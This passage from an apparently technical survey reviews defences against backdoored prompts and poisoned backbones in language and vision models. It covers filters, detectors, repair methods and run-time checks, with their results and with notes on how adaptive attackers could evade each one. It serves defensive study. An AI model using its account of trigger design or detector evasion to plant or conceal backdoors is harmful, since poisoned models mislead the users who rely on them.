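People who train their own prompts can search the examples for odd words and wrong labels. ONION, a common filter for text, uses a separate language model to measure a sentence's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. If removing a meaningless two-letter word from a film review lowers its perplexity from 400 to 90, ONION deletes the word. ONION was designed for inputs at run time, but the same check works on training sentences. Another defence, SCPD, rewrites every sentence in a fixed grammatical form, which may destroy the trigger.

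ProAttack gives such filters little to find, and robust losses and noisy-label sorting would mostly miss it too, because its trigger is ordinary wording and every label is correct. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* tested ONION and SCPD on models poisoned with full datasets, apparently by cleaning the test inputs and not the training sentences. These are the results for BERT-large:

| Dataset | No defence: clean accuracy | No defence: ASR | ONION: clean accuracy | ONION: ASR | SCPD: clean accuracy | SCPD: ASR |
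|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.0% | 99.9% | 91.9% | 81.4% | 77.2% | 31.9% |
| OLID | 84.6% | 100% | 83.1% | 99.6% | 74.1% | 98.7% |
| AG's News | 93.8% | 99.0% | 92.9% | 54.8% | 79.5% | 21.2% |

The paper concludes that ProAttack evades both defences, but this understates SCPD's effect. The ASR here is the share of triggered texts that the model gets wrong. On AG's News, the model also got 20.6% of ordinary articles wrong after SCPD rewrote them, so the rewriting seems to have removed nearly all of the backdoor, though it also lowered accuracy by 14 points. On OLID, neither defence had much effect. ONION was also inconsistent, leaving an ASR of 97.2% on AG's News with the smaller BERT-base.

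ProAttack is designed to avoid odd words, so these results are close to an adaptive test of ONION. The paper reports no attempt to find a wording that survives SCPD.

Data filters only work if the defender has the training data. Huang and colleagues point out that a prompt supplier delivers a finished prompt without the dataset. A server in federated training doesn't see the data either, so robust averaging and SABRE-FL check what the clients upload.

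### Inspecting the prompt

People can learn little about what a soft prompt does from the vocabulary words nearest to its vectors, but a trained classifier may detect patterns that people can't see. Huang and colleagues made 340 clean and 340 backdoored visual prompts for CLIP on CIFAR-10, varying the poisoning rate and the trigger's size and position. They placed each prompt on a black image and trained a network with four convolutional layers to distinguish clean prompts from backdoored ones.

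The detector classified every test prompt correctly, even when the trigger was in the bottom right corner of all the backdoored training prompts and elsewhere in all the backdoored test prompts. It relied on the whole frame in clean prompts but on small regions in backdoored ones, and the most important of these regions did not overlap the trigger.

MNTD, an existing detector, did almost as well without access to the prompt. It sends trained queries to the finished system and classifies the answers. Its AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.995 for unfamiliar trigger positions.

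Both detectors need about 60 training prompts to work reliably. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical, because a customer who can train 60 prompts doesn't need a supplier, but a marketplace that hosts thousands of prompts could meet this requirement. A larger concern is that the detector may not work on prompts for other tasks or from suppliers who train differently, since all 680 prompts came from the same procedure. A supplier with a copy of the detector could also train a prompt to fool it, an attack the experiments did not include.

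Neural Cleanse needs no training prompts. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify any picture as that class, and it raises an alarm if one class needs a far smaller change than the others. At the recommended threshold, it missed many backdoored prompts on the three image classifiers and flagged many clean ones on CLIP. The alarm also didn't reliably show whether the search had worked. In one case, Neural Cleanse found the trigger's true corner but the score stayed below the threshold. In another, it raised the alarm after looking in the wrong place.

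Huang and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor by deleting the prompt pixels with the smallest values. On the three image classifiers, the ASR fell substantially only after they deleted more than 70% of the pixels, and by then accuracy was falling too. On CLIP, accuracy held up even when they deleted the entire prompt, so a CLIP user with a suspicious prompt for a similar task may lose very little accuracy by discarding it.

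### When the supplier controls the test

These checks would not help against SWARM, whose supplier can remove the switch token before an inspection. Yang and colleagues tested the attack against Scale-Up, which brightens a picture and treats an unchanged answer as suspicious. With the switch off, Scale-Up's AUC averaged 0.49, no better than guessing. TeCo, which compares the system's answers under different kinds of image damage, also did worse against SWARM than against four older attacks in most cases. Neither result is strong evidence about the quality of the detectors, because the system they examined was behaving normally.

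Yang and colleagues also let the customer retrain the prompt on 1,000 extra clean pictures, using one of two repair methods. NAD guides the retraining with a second network trained on clean data, while I-BAU searches for harmful changes to the input and trains the prompt to resist them. SWARM's attack success rate was still at least 96% after either method, probably because the supplier still had the switch.

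The results for the older attacks are more useful to someone who downloads a prompt. Retraining a poisoned prompt on clean pictures with NAD weakens an ordinary backdoor but does not reliably remove it. Against BadNets, an attack that uses a fixed patch, NAD left an attack success rate (ASR) of only 10.1% on Caltech101, but on EuroSAT it reduced the ASR from 99.0% to only 64.6%.

### Searching the backbone for planted outputs

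BToP and similar attacks tie each trigger to a fixed output vector in the backbone. Searching for the trigger words is hard because words are discrete, so *LMSanitator* describes a way to search for these output vectors instead. The defender needs only the suspicious model and some clean sentences (2,000 in the experiments).

The method depends on two regularities. A trigger moves the model's output much further than other words do, and very different sentences end up with almost the same output once they contain the same trigger. The defender therefore inserts a few trainable vectors p at a random point in each sentence x and minimises

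$$-\lambda_D\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x\oplus p),\,f(x)\big)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\,L_{\text{div}}+\lambda_P\,L_P$$

where f is the model's output and MSE is the mean squared difference. The first term rewards vectors that move the output a long way. L_div is low when different sentences produce similar outputs, and L_P discourages the search from returning to planted vectors it has already found. The λs are weights. The search often gets stuck, so the defender repeats it from many starting points, 30 times to decide whether a model is poisoned and up to 1,000 times to find every planted vector.

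The detector correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of which were poisoned. It missed 40 of the 480 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 29 of the 480 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 6%. That rate matters more outside the laboratory, where poisoned models are presumably rare. If one downloaded model in 100 were poisoned, only about 13% of the flagged models would contain a backdoor.

The longer search found 239 of 252 planted vectors across 42 models. It also found 11 of the 12 planted vectors in two backdoored models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. PICCOLO, a leading method that searches for trigger words, found no true trigger in any of 12 poisoned models. In the same comparison, 20 attempts with LMSanitator found at least one planted vector in each model.

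A defender can keep using a poisoned backbone by monitoring its outputs. If at least 80% of the numbers in an output have the same sign as the corresponding numbers in a known planted vector, the monitor treats the input as containing a trigger. It then deletes words, first one at a time and then in longer runs, until the match disappears, and the system classifies the remaining text. Prompt tuning helps because it leaves the backbone unchanged, so the planted outputs stay the same after the search finds them.

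Across 72 combinations of attack, model and task, the monitor reduced the attack success rate to less than 1% in 40 and left it above 15% in five. But the researchers gave the monitor every planted vector, including any that the search had missed, so these figures don't reflect the search's failures. In practice, a trigger whose vector the search missed could get past the monitor.

Unlike most of the defences here, this one faced adaptive attackers. Planting one or two vectors instead of six barely helped the attacker, except on RoBERTa-large, where detection fell to between 77% and 93%. Training the model to scatter its outputs for triggered sentences worked better. With an attack called POR on RoBERTa-base, the results changed abruptly as the attacker gave scattering more weight:

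| Weight on scattering | Clean accuracy | ASR | Poisoned models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 6 | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| 7 | 88% | 41% | 3% |

The paper calls the method robust to such attacks, but an attacker willing to accept an attack success rate (ASR) of 78% had a 50% chance of escaping detection. The attacker can no longer control which wrong label the model outputs, because the scattered outputs don't lead to a single class.

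The method also covers only backdoors with planted output vectors, so it would miss one in a supplied prompt, as in PPT.

### Cancelling a backdoor with another prompt

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, try to repair a poisoned text classifier without changing its weights. They add one set of trainable tokens, t, to imitate the trigger and another, p, to cancel it. With y as the correct label and y′ as the attacker's target, the basic problem is

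$$\min_{p}\Big[w\,L(p\oplus x,\,y)-\min_{t}L(p\oplus t\oplus x,\,y')\Big]$$

The inner problem finds the imitation trigger t that most strongly produces the target label despite the prompt p. The outer problem adjusts p until even that trigger fails. The weight on ordinary accuracy is set by w. In practice, the defender alternates between 100 steps on t and 100 steps on p, for 25 rounds. An extra loss keeps the model's internal features for clean text close to their original values. If the target label is unknown, the defender repeats this for each label and picks the one with the strongest and steadiest signs of a backdoor.

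The imitation doesn't need to match the real trigger word for word. Each token in t is a weighted mixture of vocabulary words, so it can represent things that no single word does. Longer imitations worked better on ten models with triggers at least six tokens long, where the ASR after repair was 76.0% with one imitation token and 20.2% with ten.

The main test used 100 poisoned classifiers of product reviews and two or four clean examples. With four examples, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 91.1% to 10.6%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 88.4% to 75.2%. DBS, an earlier method that reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the whole model, reached the same ASR with an accuracy of 71.2%. The repaired classifiers got about a quarter of ordinary reviews wrong and gave the target label to only about a tenth of triggered ones, so they had probably become less likely to give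 that label to any review.

Zhang and colleagues also repaired BERT classifiers for SST-2 after five other attacks:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWP, spreads the backdoor over many layers | 99.8% | 21.6% | 91.3% | 90.2% |
| EP, changes only the trigger word's vector | 100% | 12.9% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| NeuBA, ties triggers to fixed outputs | 60.8% | 10.3% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
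| TrojanLM, hides the trigger in natural text | 87.7% | 34.9% | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| SynBkd, uses sentence structure | 90.8% | 55.9% | 90.5% | 89.1% |

None of the attackers knew about PromptFix, but one existing attack, SOS, happened to exploit a weakness in it. PromptFix removes a backdoor gradually, relying on partial matches to the trigger, and SOS trains a model to ignore incomplete versions of its trigger. After the repair, SOS still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 72.1%. Having the model vote on five copies of each text, with ten tokens masked in each, reduced the ASR to 31.2%.

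A defender could in principle put the cancelling tokens next to a suspicious soft prompt on a clean backbone, but the experiments did not test this. A defender with trusted examples could just train a new prompt instead.

### Checking inputs at run time

A defender who can't find the backdoor may still catch the inputs that activate it. STRIP overlays a picture with other pictures and measures how much the model's answer varies, since a strong trigger keeps the answer the same. It needs clean pictures to set a threshold, and Huang and colleagues used 2,000. When the trigger was a fixed patch, STRIP missed at most 1.4% of triggered pictures and rejected at most 3.7% of clean ones. SentiNet, which looks for a small region that controls the answer by itself, missed 35.2% of triggered pictures on CLIP.

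Huang and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew about both checks and chose a weaker trigger, with an ASR of 61.6% on the ResNet-50. Of the pictures with this trigger, 37.1% passed SentiNet and 87.2% passed STRIP. The trigger fails on 38.4% of pictures, so those that passed SentiNet could all be failed attacks. But at least roughly half of all triggered pictures must have both passed STRIP and received the target label.

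Cleaning every picture with a denoising network worked against the triggers but made the system too inaccurate to be useful. On CLIP, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 4.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 92.7% to 40.7%.

For text, the 2024 weight-poisoning study by Zhao and colleagues turns a weakness of prompt tuning into a detector. Prompt tuning rarely erases a backdoor in the backbone, so the defender trains a second prompt on the same poisoned backbone with randomly assigned labels. This prompt learns nothing useful about ordinary text, and on a two-class task its confidence stays near 50%. A trigger still produces the target label with high confidence, so the system rejects any input whose confidence exceeds a threshold. These are results for BERT with prompt tuning on SST-2:

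| Defence | Rare word: clean accuracy | Rare word: ASR | Fixed sentence: clean accuracy | Fixed sentence: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 98.8% | 91.8% | 99.8% |
| ONION | 89.6% | 23.5% | 90.2% | 93.5% |
| Translation into German and back | 89.3% | 23.7% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| SCPD | 81.9% | 43.1% | 82.4% | 39.8% |
| Confidence filter | 89.1% | 7.8% | 85.7% | 17.7% |

ONION fails against a fixed trigger sentence because none of the sentence's words looks out of place. The confidence filter works better, though it lowered accuracy by 6 points in that case, presumably because it rejected clean reviews. These tests use standard attacks that predate the filter. An attacker who knew about it could try to plant a backdoor that produces the target label with only moderate confidence. The filter also depends on the backdoor being in the backbone, so training a second prompt on a clean backbone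 would not reveal a poisoned prompt from a supplier.

SCOUT, the 2025 defence by Afane and colleagues, deletes one token of an input at a time and measures how far the model's score for the target label falls. Deleting a trigger should lower the score sharply even if the trigger fits the sentence perfectly, a case ONION handles poorly. SCOUT needs one extra run of the model per token. Afane and colleagues tested it on their own attacks, whose triggers suit the context, such as medical terms in a clinical text. They designed those attacks to evade filters for odd words, not SCOUT. An attacker who knew about SCOUT might insert two triggers that each work alone, so that deleting either one changes little.

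### Measures for people who train or download prompts

The easiest precaution is to download the backbone from its original publisher and compare the file's checksum with the published one. This rules out tampering after publication, but not a backdoor already in the published release. If a text model's backbone comes from anywhere else, a search for planted outputs is worth running, though a clean result doesn't prove that the backbone is safe.

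Training a new prompt from random starting values on trusted data is the most dependable way to remove a supplier's backdoor, because nothing from the old prompt remains. Continuing to train the supplied prompt is much less effective, as the EuroSAT result with BadNets showed. Neither method reliably fixes a poisoned backbone. Trust in the data has to be based on its source, because someone who inspects the examples can still miss clean-label poison. Developers who have a language model write the prompt can read the result, and they can use markers to separate user questions from the real feedback during optimisation.

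Someone who has to use a supplied prompt should first compare it with a handwritten prompt, or no prompt, on their own test set. BadCLIP's poisoned prompt would have failed that comparison on new pet breeds, but many of the backdoored prompts in these studies lost less than 1 point of accuracy and would have passed.

Next, the tester adds possible triggers, such as patches, rare words or stock phrases, to clean held-out examples and checks whether one label comes up more often than it does with a clean prompt. If none of 300 inputs with a particular trigger gets a suspicious label, that trigger's true success rate is probably below 1%, but other triggers could still work. A tester can try every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary, but there are about a billion pairs of tokens, and too many patterns of faint noise to list. Because of attacks like SWARM, the tests also have to run on the customer's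 own machines.
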